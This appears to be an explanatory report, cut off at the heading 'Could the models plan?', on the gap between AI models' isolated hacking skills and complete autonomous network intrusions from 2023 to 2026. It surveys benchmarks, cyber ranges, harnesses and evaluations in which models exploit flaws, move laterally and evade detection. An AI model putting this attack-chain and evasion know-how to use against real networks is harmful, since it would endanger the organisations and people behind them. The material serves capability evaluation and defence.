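# AI Hacking Skills and Complete Intrusions: The Gap Between Them, 2023 to 2026

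## What an intrusion involves, and why strong parts do not guarantee a working whole

To break into an organisation's computer network, an attacker has to find a way in, steal passwords, move from one machine to the next and reach the target. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write and run code, and since 2023 researchers have tested how well they do these tasks. The models became good at single tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, well before any model could carry out a complete break-in on its own. This report covers how large that gap was, why it existed and how much of it remains.

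By December 2026, AI models had taken over a well-defended simulated company network without human help, and Google had reported a real attack that ran with no human operator. Neither result shows that a model can reliably take over a well-defended network while its staff are watching and responding.

The simulated network belongs to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. Two OpenAI models took it over in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group described the real attack in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published two weeks earlier. Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the hackers ran the attack with tools that sacrificed stealth for speed and left conspicuous traces.

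A component skill is the ability to do one hacking task, such as finding a flaw or writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). An end-to-end intrusion is an attack that goes through every stage, from first contact with a target to the final objective.

### The stages of a break-in

Tarnbrook Valves, an invented company, has 200 employees, an office network and a separate network for its engineers. An attacker wants the design files for its next product.

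The attacker starts with reconnaissance, listing the company's websites, its remote-login page, the software that runs them and the names of its staff. The skill is mostly patient collection and sorting, because only a handful of the several hundred facts collected will matter.

The next step is initial access, which means getting from outside to inside. At Tarnbrook, an employee uses the same password for work and for a shopping site that leaked it years ago, and the remote-login page accepts it. A deceptive email might also have worked, but that requires persuasive writing. Exploiting a software flaw might have worked too, but that requires research and exploit writing, especially if the flaw is a zero-day, which the software's maker does not know about and for which no fix exists. Attackers often do not need anything so difficult. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI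 and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of them got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials.

The attacker now has a foothold, which is initial access to a machine inside the network. That access could be lost if the employee changes the password or switches the computer off, so the attacker has to make it last. This requires the knowledge of a good system administrator.

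Credential theft follows. A technician once repaired this computer, and traces of the technician's login are still on it. Recovering them requires knowing how operating systems store secrets, and sometimes some cryptography. The next stage, privilege escalation, means going from an ordinary user's rights to an administrator's. At Tarnbrook this takes almost no work, because the technician's account already has those rights. Elsewhere the attacker might have to find a second flaw, perhaps before they can reach any credentials, so the order of these two stages often changes.

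The attacker uses the technician's login to move from one office computer to others. This is called lateral movement, and it requires mapping the network and working out which login opens which machine. Eventually the attacker finds a server that the office and the engineers share, and goes through it to reach the objective. The attacker must then pick the right files out of many thousands and get them out of the network without anyone noticing.

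Each stage uses something that an earlier one produced, so security specialists call the sequence an attack chain. The seven stages above follow Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), for which the American consultancy tested 18 models on a live network. Other lists divide the process differently. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind based the tests in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* on an older seven-stage list from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The first five stages of that list cover getting in and establishing a presence on a machine, and lateral movement has no stage of its own. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, lists 14 attacker "tactics". A claim that a model "completed five of seven stages" therefore means little unless the reader knows which list of stages was used.

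### What belongs to no single stage

The Tarnbrook story goes more smoothly than real intrusions usually do. Suppose the technician's login does not work on the shared server. The attacker has to notice this, which can be hard because some systems fail without an error message. The attacker then has to remember another login, found two hours ago on a different machine, and decide whether to try it here or look for another way across. Every failed login may also raise an alarm.

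Besides hacking techniques, an intrusion requires the ability to plan, remember, recognize failure, choose another route, and evade detection by security tools and staff. These abilities matter at every stage, but tests that cover one stage at a time barely measure most of them.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, made this the basis of its benchmark *CyScenarioBench*, which separates three levels of testing. A task-level test asks for one action, such as adjusting a piece of code. A path-level test requires several steps along one branch of an attack. A campaign-level test is a full simulated attack with several possible routes, obstacles and uncertain information. The failures Irregular looks for at the higher levels differ in kind from a badly written exploit. The model may lose track of a long session, take the wrong branch, plan its way into a dead end, or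 act on a picture of the network that is no longer true. At Tarnbrook, the last of these could happen if a command to gain administrator rights failed and the model carried on as if it had worked, wasting its next ten actions.

According to Irregular, models commonly do well on single tasks but fail when they must sequence them or recover from their own mistakes. The company published the benchmark's design without scores, so this is an experienced tester's judgment, not a measurement. In Irregular's later *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the OpenAI model averaged 100% on separate challenges in vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored only 52% on evasion, against Sol's 51%.

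AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that when a model stalls partway through a simulated attack, it is often hard to tell from the record of its progress whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to plan and act over a long stretch. The difference matters because someone could supply a missing technique with a ready-made tool, but a model that plans poorly would use every tool badly.

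### Puzzles, simulated networks and the meanings of "end-to-end"

Researchers mostly test component skills with capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), a format from hacking competitions. The organisers plant a weakness in a program or small system and hide a string of characters, the flag, behind it. Retrieving the flag solves the task, so scoring is automatic. A narrow task also isolates the skill being tested. Rodriguez and colleagues limited their exploitation challenges to a single service, machine, protocol or application so that a model could not bypass the flaw by, for example, finding a stolen password.

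That cleanness makes the exercise less realistic. The solver knows that a weakness exists, roughly where it is, and that the challenge was built to be solvable. A real attacker may spend a day on a server that has no weakness to find.

To test a whole attack, researchers build a cyber range, a simulated network of many machines. AISI describes its ranges as hosts, services and vulnerabilities that experts arrange into sequential attack chains. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. A range restores much of what a CTF removes, including the need to remember things and to choose between machines. How much depends on the design, and descriptions of results are hard to interpret because people use "end-to-end" in at least three senses.

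An attack is end-to-end in *coverage* if it includes every stage from reconnaissance to objective, and in *autonomy* if no human helps after the opening instruction. Some readers will also take the phrase to imply *realism*, meaning that the attack faces a hardened target with employees going about their work and active defenders. A hardened target has up-to-date software and deliberate security controls. Active defenders are people or systems that watch a network and respond to an attack while it happens.

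A result can have one of these properties without the others. The Last Ones tests autonomy, but the model starts with access to the network, and nobody defends the network. An operation against real companies in which human operators approve the main decisions is somewhat realistic but not autonomous.

Zero Energy, the hardened range of December 2026, is a mixed case. The models received only an objective, so they were fully autonomous. Coverage was incomplete because, as Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the models only had to recover one administrator's password in scrambled form, and a fault in the range's router let them reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The range was only partly realistic, since the network had endpoint protection (security software on the individual machines) and several other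 serious controls, but no response team or real users.

A real target can also be easy to break into. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, and added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). An automated break-in at a company with old software and reused passwords has real victims, but it is weak evidence about what would happen at a bank.

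OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber capability combines several of these properties. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as meeting the threshold if, with no human help, it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many important, hardened systems that people really use, or if it can devise and carry out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". A model could therefore meet the threshold through extreme skill at one component, finding and exploiting zero-days, without ever completing an intrusion. The definition covers hardening and autonomy but does not mention defenders who respond.

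### The arithmetic of a long chain

Why should a model that is good at every step fail at the whole? Part of the answer is multiplication. Suppose an attack has *n* steps, the model succeeds at each with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. For a chain of 32 steps, the length of The Last Ones, the results look like this:

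| Success per step | Average steps completed before a failure | Whole chain, no retries | Whole chain, one retry per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% | 92% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% | 99.7% |

A model with a 90% chance of success at each step would complete the whole intrusion in about one attempt in thirty. To complete it in half of all attempts, the model would need a success rate of almost 98% at every step.

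The last column assumes that the model notices each failure and gets one more independent try. At 95% per try, both tries fail only 0.25% of the time (5% of 5%), so each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and all 32 steps succeed 92% of the time, up from 19% without retries. In a long chain, recovery matters at least as much as skill, since cutting the failure rate per step from 5% to 1% without allowing retries would raise the 19% only to 72%.

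The table also shows why two accurate descriptions of the same model can sound so different. At 95% per step, the model gets through 15 of 32 steps on average, nearly half the attack, but completes the whole attack in fewer than one run in five. AISI plots the average number of steps each model completes, which is a good way to see early progress but is not a completion rate.

Booz Allen found a similar pattern. In its first round of tests, 17 of the 18 models got into the network on their own, but only one could complete the full chain. The consultancy works for the US government and uses its report to argue for faster American investment in AI for attack and defence, which is a reason to be wary of its more dramatic language. The scores, however, are based on the network's logs, not on the models' reports of what they did.

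The calculation is simplified, and it goes wrong in more than one direction. Steps are not equally hard. If 31 steps each have a 99% chance of success and one has a 10% chance, perhaps because it requires unusual cryptography, the average is still 96% per step. With 32 equal steps at that rate, the chance of completing them all would be 29%, but the actual chance is 7%. One weak skill can greatly reduce the chance of completing the whole intrusion, and an average over many separate tasks will hide that weakness.

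The steps are also not independent. A model that has misunderstood the network will probably fail the second try for the same reason as the first, so retries help less than the table suggests. Some failures allow no second try, such as when an attempt crashes the server or locks the account. If someone is watching, each retry also raises the chance of discovery. Dependence can also help the attacker. A complete map of the network, or an administrator's password found early, makes many later steps easier, so the whole chain succeeds more often than multiplying the success rates of the individual steps would predict.

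Finally, real networks usually have more than one path through them. If Tarnbrook had three entirely separate routes to the design files, each with a 19% chance of success, an attacker who could try all three would reach them about 48% of the time. A range with a single planned chain may therefore understate what a model could do in a real network. But the attacker would still have to find the other routes and recognise when to give up on the current one.

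### Harnesses and token budgets

Whether a model gets a second try depends on how the tester has set it up. A language model alone only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a loop. In the loop, the model proposes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model proposes the next command. A good harness can keep a list of discovered passwords or prompt the model to check whether its last action worked, so it can supply some of the abilities that an intrusion needs across its stages.

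A harness can make a large difference. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reported that only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished the live network in the tests, and that a modest harness then closed the gap. If a harness can do that, at least some of the unaided models' failures came from poor coordination of skills they already had. A ranking of unaided models is then a poor guide to what an attacker with decent software could do.

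The other setting is the token budget, the amount of text that a model may process in one attempt. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Budgets usually cover both what the model reads and what it writes, and long attacks use them up quickly. A run of 100 million tokens on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) examined the effect of larger token budgets. Models received far more tokens than tests normally allow and could submit answers repeatedly. When a session grew too long for the model's context window, the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary the model had written. This lets a long attempt continue, but the model may lose any password the summary leaves out.

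Repeated submissions raised scores by 6 to 17 percentage points on all five benchmarks where the researchers measured the effect. These benchmarks covered software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, not hacking, so the results apply to intrusions only by analogy. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, further attempts added 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and only 9 when they did not. On three of the five benchmarks, however, this feedback made no significant difference to final success.

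McFadyen and colleagues also distinguish *reach*, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of five attempts, from *reliability*, how often it solves a task within its reach. Newer models scored higher on both in a set of 71 CTFs. Reach may be enough for a single puzzle, because an attacker can run the model five times and keep the best result. In a chain of 32 steps, the chance of finishing depends on the model's reliability at every step.

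The scores of all ten models that AISI tested on those 71 puzzles were still rising at the limit of 50 million tokens. A low score on a small token budget may only mean that the model ran out of tokens, and part of the apparent progress between an early test and a later one may come from a larger budget.

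## Isolated skills, 2023 to 2026: from beginner puzzles to unknown software flaws

In late 2023 the best AI models completed fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, which require less than a year of security experience. By the autumn of 2025 they completed about half, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. That year AISI tested the first model able to complete any of its expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience.

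Those scores measure component skills, and they depend heavily on what the tester gives the model at the start. The earliest puzzles came from student competitions. Researchers then gave models written descriptions of real flaws to exploit, and from 2024, AI systems found unreported flaws in real software. Each change removed some help, but models still received some in even the hardest tests of 2026.

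### Puzzles timed against people

Two early benchmarks took their CTFs from student competitions. InterCode-CTF (2023) used one for high-school pupils, and its puzzles took the benchmark's creators an average of 3.5 minutes each. The NYU CTF Dataset (2024) used a university competition. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) pointed out two weaknesses: organisers had judged the puzzles' difficulty before anyone had played, and many of the puzzles were old enough to have been in models' training data. On the NYU set, Claude 3 beat the median human score for the 2022 finals but scored no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended.

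Zhang and colleagues built their own benchmark from 40 puzzles used in four professional-level competitions between 2022 and 2024. They wrote a solution script for each puzzle so that a computer could check that it was solvable. They measured difficulty by first-solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve the puzzle during the competition. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

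First-solve time is based on how long people actually took rather than on an organiser's estimate. But it is the fastest team's time, so most professionals would need longer, and the same puzzle may look harder in a small competition than in a large one.

Eight models each attempted every puzzle once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 7 of the 40 (17.5%), and GPT-4o came second with 12.5%. The models had some success on 73% of the puzzles that human teams had solved within 11 minutes, and none on those that took the teams longer.

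To see where the models got stuck, the researchers also split each puzzle into questions leading up to the flag. For a puzzle involving a login page with one-time codes, the first question was which file contained the account credentials. Across all the puzzles, OpenAI's o1-preview answered 46.8% of these questions correctly, the highest share of any model. Yet it captured only 10% of the flags, with or without the questions. On the hardest puzzle, hints about the right cryptographic technique did not help any model.

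The harness was basic, allowing 15 actions per puzzle and showing the model only its last three. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose to 20% with a fuller terminal and three attempts. The same terminal lowered GPT-4o's score, perhaps because the extra options complicated the task.

By April 2026, both Claude Mythos Preview and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 100% on the 35 of the benchmark's 40 puzzles that Anthropic ran, according to *Section 3*, an online digest of the company's test results. Better harnesses and larger token budgets may explain part of the rise in scores, but in 2024 no model scored above 20% without hints, whichever harness Zhang and colleagues tried.

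### What a written description was worth

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 15 real flaws in open-source software, most of it for websites, rather than on artificial puzzles. All were "one-day" flaws, which are public but not yet patched by many users. Fourteen came from the CVE list, a public catalogue whose entries describe software flaws but often do not explain how to exploit them. The researchers rebuilt the vulnerable systems in isolation so that no real users were at risk.

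Given the catalogue description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one of five attempts. Its success rate on a single attempt was 40%. The other nine models, all weaker, exploited none. Memory does not explain GPT-4's result, since it exploited nine of the 11 flaws that became public after its training data ended. Two widely used vulnerability scanners also exploited none, but that comparison is of little use because the scanners cannot exploit flaws on their own and the researchers could not run them on several of the targets.

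Fang and colleagues then took the descriptions away, and GPT-4's success fell from 87% to 7%, or one flaw in 15.

The obvious explanation is that finding a flaw is harder than using one. To find a flaw, an attacker has to guess at many places where a program might break and quickly abandon the wrong guesses. An attacker who already knows the flaw can assume that a failed attempt contained a mistake and try again.

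But finding the flaw was only part of GPT-4's difficulty. Without the descriptions, it still identified the correct flaw in five of the 15 cases. If the descriptions had only saved it the search, its earlier success rate of 87% implies that it should have exploited about four of those five, but it exploited one. A description also confirms that the flaw is real and adds details about it, so the model can concentrate on that flaw instead of dividing its effort among several guesses. Five cases are too few to measure this effect, but they suggest that a model could identify a flaw well before it could exploit it.

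GPT-4 also did not work longer when it lacked the description, taking about 21 actions per attempt without it and 24 with it. The researchers suspected that the model's limited context window was partly responsible, and proposed adding a planner and helper agents. They tried teams of agents in a follow-up from the same year, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that these teams, whose members passed messages to one another, could exploit flaws that nobody had described to them.

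AI's weakness at finding flaws was only partly reassuring for defenders in 2024. Attackers can also read the CVE list, and if an organisation takes weeks to install a fix, they have weeks to exploit the flaw using only its published description.

### Flaws in real software

Google's first success with an unreported flaw also began with a hint. Its agent, Big Sleep, is a joint project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days. In October 2024 the agent found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software.

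The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones by hand. It then gave the agent a change with its explanation and asked it to find related problems the change might not have fixed. Programmers who make a mistake in one place have often made a similar one elsewhere, so the past change narrows the search. The team chose this method because it removes much of the ambiguity of open-ended research. The same ambiguity caused GPT-4 to fail in the test without descriptions.

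In the successful run, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro, the agent's first test failed because it relied on an extension that was not installed. The agent recognised the cause and switched to a built-in feature. It eventually crashed the program through a slightly different bug from the one it was looking for. This is a small example of the recovery that a long intrusion requires, made easier here because a crash is an obvious sign of success.

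Afterwards the team tried to find the flaw by fuzzing, the standard automated method, which feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until one breaks it. The fuzzer did not find it in 150 hours of processor time. The team still thought a fuzzer designed for the specific target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep at finding flaws.

In 2025 Big Sleep found a more serious SQLite flaw, again after a tip. Google writes in *A summer of security* that only attackers knew of the flaw and that the company's threat intelligence helped Big Sleep find it. Google also said it had foiled attempts to exploit the flaw but refused to explain how, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the intelligence had already narrowed the search.

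DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition for systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, reports that the rules prohibited human interaction and that teams earned points for finding flaws, proving that they existed and patching them correctly.

In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. They found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. The finalists also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. On average, a task cost about $152 and a patch took 45 minutes.

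These totals combine the work of all seven teams, so they overstate what any one system could do. They also reflect more than language models, since DARPA's programme manager credited the combination of AI with other security techniques. But the competition is better evidence of autonomy than Big Sleep's first find, because nobody could choose promising code for the systems once a round had begun. It did not require the systems to write exploits that give an attacker control, which can be much harder than proving that a flaw exists.

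XBOW, an American company, tested its AI system on live websites without access to their source code. It did this through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform where companies pay outsiders to report flaws. In 2025 the system reached first place in the platform's US ranking. By August it had topped the worldwide ranking for the second quarter, and the company then stopped pursuing the ranking (Waisman, 2025, *XBOW on HackerOne*).

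XBOW's own post, *The Road to Top 1*, says that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners", but the figures in the post do not support this. Of nearly 1,060 reports, the companies had resolved 130 and acknowledged another 303, about 41% in total. Another 208 were duplicates of flaws already reported, 209 were classed as "informative", and 36 did not apply. Most of the rest were awaiting a decision. Duplicates are real flaws, so the system was right more than 41% of the time, but far from always.

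This kind of ranking also rewards volume. XBOW's system can scan thousands of web applications at once, which no human competitor can do, so first place does not mean that it was better than the best human at any one target. Staff helped to interpret the bounty programmes' rules, and the security team reviewed each report before submission, as HackerOne requires for automated tools. The system found the flaws automatically, and in one 90-day period the companies rated 54 of the reported flaws critical and 242 high.

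XBOW had to build separate "validators" to catch false alarms by checking each supposed flaw, often with ordinary software. For example, if the model reports that a website will run an attacker's script, a validator opens the page in a browser and checks whether the script runs. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who led the work, credits the system's success to these checks and warns against trusting a language model's report that a flaw exists.

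### The tests of 2026

By 2026 AISI had 95 CTFs in four tiers of difficulty. The easier ones stopped being informative first, because every leading model had been able to solve all the basic tasks since at least February. On the expert tier, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%, Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. No model had completed an expert task before April 2025.

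The gap between the top two is within the margin of error. It is also smaller than the change in Mythos's own score since April, when AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* put it at 73% on expert tasks. The lead of about 16 points over GPT-5.4 is harder to dismiss. Two companies reached this level within weeks of each other. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, noted that sceptics were already citing GPT-5.5's similar results against Anthropic's description of Mythos as exceptional.

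AISI also uses its narrow tasks to estimate time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more. Mythos solved all six on every attempt, even with a low limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth after AISI removed the limit. AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that some of the latest models are at the limit of what this set can measure.

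Models failed about three in ten attempts at expert-level tasks but almost never failed the longest tasks. Both can be true because a long task is not always a difficult one. A task may take a person all day because it requires a lot of careful reading, which a model does quickly, while a shorter task may depend on a single idea that the model never has.

OpenAI also stopped using its own CTFs and CVE-Bench, a test on known flaws, for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, because both had become too easy. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the replacements, which focus on exploit writing and related skills. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

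| Test | Starting material | What counts as success | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in V8, with their fixes | Running the attacker's code; partial credit; results of five attempts combined | 78.5% | 100% |
| SRE-Bench | 262 compiled programs, without source code | Meeting all six objectives; best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws, each with proof that it can be triggered | Running the attacker's code through the intended flaw; no partial credit | Lower than Astra | 42.4% |
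| Sandbox Bench | Source code of 22 targets, all but one with a zero-day | Retrieving a flag | 4.5% | 45.5% |

V8 is the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Attackers value flaws in it highly, so its developers protect it heavily. Sol's ExploitBench score comes from Penligent, a security vendor that repeated OpenAI's figures. Astra's ExploitGym score comes from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

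Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, partly because the two tests have different scoring rules. The perfect ExploitBench score means that Astra got its own code to run for each of the 41 flaws at least once in five attempts. It did not have to use the flaw it was given. In one case it failed to exploit that flaw but succeeded with a different one it recalled from V8's history. That exploit would not have counted on ExploitGym, where a second AI system checks that the exploit used the intended flaw. ExploitGym also covers a much wider range of software, including the core of the Linux operating system.

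OpenAI thinks Astra's memory of old flaws may have inflated the 100% score, so it built a second version of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test, which recall cannot explain.

Sandbox Bench is the closest of the four to the condition in which GPT-4 failed in 2024, since the model gets the source code but no description of the flaw. The targets include programs that read complicated file formats and programs that run other software in a confined space. Astra broke ten of the 22 targets, and Sol broke one. The targets differ too much from GPT-4's to compare these results directly with its one in 15, but finding and using a flaw without a description had gone from rare to something the best model did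 nearly half the time. Astra scored slightly higher here (45.5%) than on ExploitGym (42.4%), which supplies the flaw, but the tests' targets and scoring rules differ too much to show whether finding flaws was still the harder part.

### What such tasks supply for free

*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (Axios, 2026) reported in July that several companies were building more realistic tests. It also quoted Stanford's warning that benchmarks meant to last for years were reaching their ceiling "in months". Higher scores on the old format would add little, because it doesn't require a model to do all of an attacker's work.

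Tests of isolated skills supply the target. A CTF specifies the machine to attack, and ExploitBench provides the exact version of the software. When XBOW moved to HackerOne, it had to choose among hundreds of thousands of possible targets. The company built a scoring system to decide which were worth attacking, and software to recognise near-identical copies of the same website.

The CTF format also guarantees that every program has a flaw, which hides the effort wasted on false alarms. Suppose that a model recognises 90% of real flaws and wrongly reports one in 5% of sound programs. In a set of CTFs, every program it flags is a correct call. If 20 of 1,000 programs at Tarnbrook Valves and its suppliers have a flaw, the model will flag 18 of those and 49 sound ones, so almost three-quarters of its alarms will be false. An intruder at Tarnbrook would therefore waste most of their effort, even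 though the model's skill is the same in both cases.

The flag also settles whether an attempt has worked. Cybench gives credit as soon as the flag appears in a program's output, so the model need not submit it or even recognise that it has succeeded. Real software rarely offers such a definite sign of success, and even test designers struggle to replace it. OpenAI had to improve the grading of SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark for finding flaws in browser software, because the public version could not reliably establish which flaw had caused a crash. An intruder looking for Tarnbrook's design files has no grader and may copy outdated drawings without noticing.

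Finally, these tests don't penalise noise, meaning activity that could alert defenders. A model can crash a program, guess a hundred passwords or repeat a failed exploit, and the score will count only the success. Several of the results above take the best of four or five attempts, which is reasonable if no defender is watching. Astra's weakest area in Irregular's tests was evasion, the component skill that depends most on working quietly. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that CTFs may be nearing their ceiling and calls for tests with active defenders. XBOW faced a mild penalty for noise on HackerOne, where one company that did not allow automatic scanners removed it from its programme.

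## 2025: tests of the whole chain show where it broke

In 2025 researchers began testing models on every stage of an attack, not only on finding and exploiting flaws. Some wrote separate challenges for each stage, while others had models attack complete networks. The models often chose a useless next step, made small mistakes in long series of commands, lost track of the network or misread the results of their actions. A good harness prevented many of these failures, so the same model could fail in one test and do well in another.

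### The expensive stages of an attack

In March 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their framework, which starts from the time and money an attack requires of human attackers. Finding a zero-day can take specialists months, so most criminals can't carry out attacks that depend on one. If a model did most of that work, many more people could attempt these attacks. Speeding up a stage that already took little time or money would change much less.

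The team reviewed over 12,000 real attempts to misuse AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, and consulted experts and public reports of major incidents. It then selected seven typical attack chains based on how common and harmful they were and how much AI might help. The paper names only six: phishing (deceptive messages), malware, denial of service (flooding a system until it stops working), interception of communications, SQL injection (smuggling commands into a website's database) and zero-day attacks.

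In each chain the researchers looked for bottlenecks, the stages where attackers tend to get stuck and defenders have the best chance of stopping them. They considered how much time, labour and expertise each stage takes, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. They compared their method to measuring inflation, for which economists price the same basket of goods every year. The researchers proposed to price the same set of attacks for every new model, so that a sudden fall in the cost of one stage would stand out.

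They then worked with outside organisations to build 50 new challenges aimed at the bottlenecks. None came from a public competition, so the model could not have seen the solutions in training. Some tested one flaw on one machine, some required the model to work across a small network, and some had to be completed without alerting security software.

The researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, allowing it 30 commands per attempt. It solved 12 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, six of the eight easy ones and four of the 28 medium ones. The paper's total includes none of the 12 hard ones, although its detailed results list a 10% success rate on one of them. The model succeeded in 16% of all 1,270 attempts.

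The results varied widely by skill. The model solved 40% of the challenges in operational security (avoiding detection and hiding who is behind an attack), 30% in malware development, 11% in reconnaissance and only 6% in exploiting flaws. There were 50 challenges in total, so each group is small, and one or two more solutions would change its percentage noticeably.

The model did best at avoiding detection, although evasion was still a weak point of far stronger models in 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that these challenges were easier because they rarely required a long series of perfectly written commands. The detailed results point to another reason, which is that the model sometimes had information about how the detector worked. It searched a large file system without setting off the alarm in 50% of attempts when it could see the detection method, but in only 5% when it could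 not. Against a real security product, it succeeded in 10% of attempts, even with full information about the detection method. An intruder at Tarnbrook Valves would not normally have that information.

Most failures were of two kinds. The model made small mistakes in its commands, such as using an option that did not exist, and a longer attack gave it more chances to make them. It also reasoned poorly about strategy, falling back on generic attacks or repeatedly trying slight variations of one failed idea. Generic attacks were the main cause of failure in the exploitation challenges.

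The researchers judged that the model could not carry out an end-to-end attack or give significant help with a high-impact one. That was a reasonable reading of the scores, but 30 commands is very few, not even one for each of the 32 steps in AISI's range The Last Ones. Most of the challenges also tested stages separately, so they could show which stages were weak but not what happens when a model has to join them.

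### Incalmo: the model plans and other software acts

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could link hacking steps into a complete intrusion. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, built simulated networks and asked models to reach valuable data or machines deep inside them. They based one network on the 2017 attack on the credit-reporting company Equifax, in which the attackers entered two web servers through a known flaw, found login details stored as plain text, and used them to copy data from 48 databases.

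In the first round, which Anthropic described in June 2025, the researchers tested six models on ten networks of 25 to 50 machines. No unaided model completed an attack on any network, and only Claude Sonnet 3.5 managed to extract a single file. When the researchers added a software layer called Incalmo, models fully took over five of the ten and partly took over four more.

A later version of the study used 40 networks and gave each system five attempts of up to 75 minutes. It compared Claude Sonnet 4 using Incalmo with the same model using the best ordinary harness. That harness was a command line with instructions the team wrote with an outside expert.

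| Result on 40 networks | Sonnet 4 with a command line | Sonnet 4 with Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| Reached at least one valuable target in at least one attempt | 3 | 37 |
| Reached at least one in all five attempts | 0 | 28 |
| Obtained every valuable target, all attempts combined | 0 | 9 |

With Incalmo, the model chooses from five tasks instead of writing commands for the target network. It can scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher rights, search a machine for information, or take data out. Conventional software with no language model then carries out the task using established tools. Other parts of Incalmo keep a database of everything discovered so far, work out which routes through the network are open, and maintain a stable connection to each captured machine.

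In the Equifax simulation, Sonnet 4 first had Incalmo take over a web server that offered no way further into the network. The model then turned to the other web server, found the stored login details there and used them to reach the databases. Incalmo could copy the data from all 48 databases in 54 minutes. No successful attack in the study cost more than $15 in model fees.

Singer and colleagues compared the ordinary harnesses' logs with correct solutions to find out why the harnesses had failed. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of the tasks that the best ordinary harness attempted were irrelevant to the goal, and it carried out another 6% to 41% incorrectly. When it broke into a machine, it often repeated the break-in for every new command instead of setting up a lasting connection. This approach became less reliable with each machine added to the chain.

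The models' working memory also filled with clutter. In one run, Sonnet 4 issued 108 commands, one of which returned more than 30,000 characters of file names. The researchers think such long records made it harder for models to keep to a plan.

### Could the models plan?

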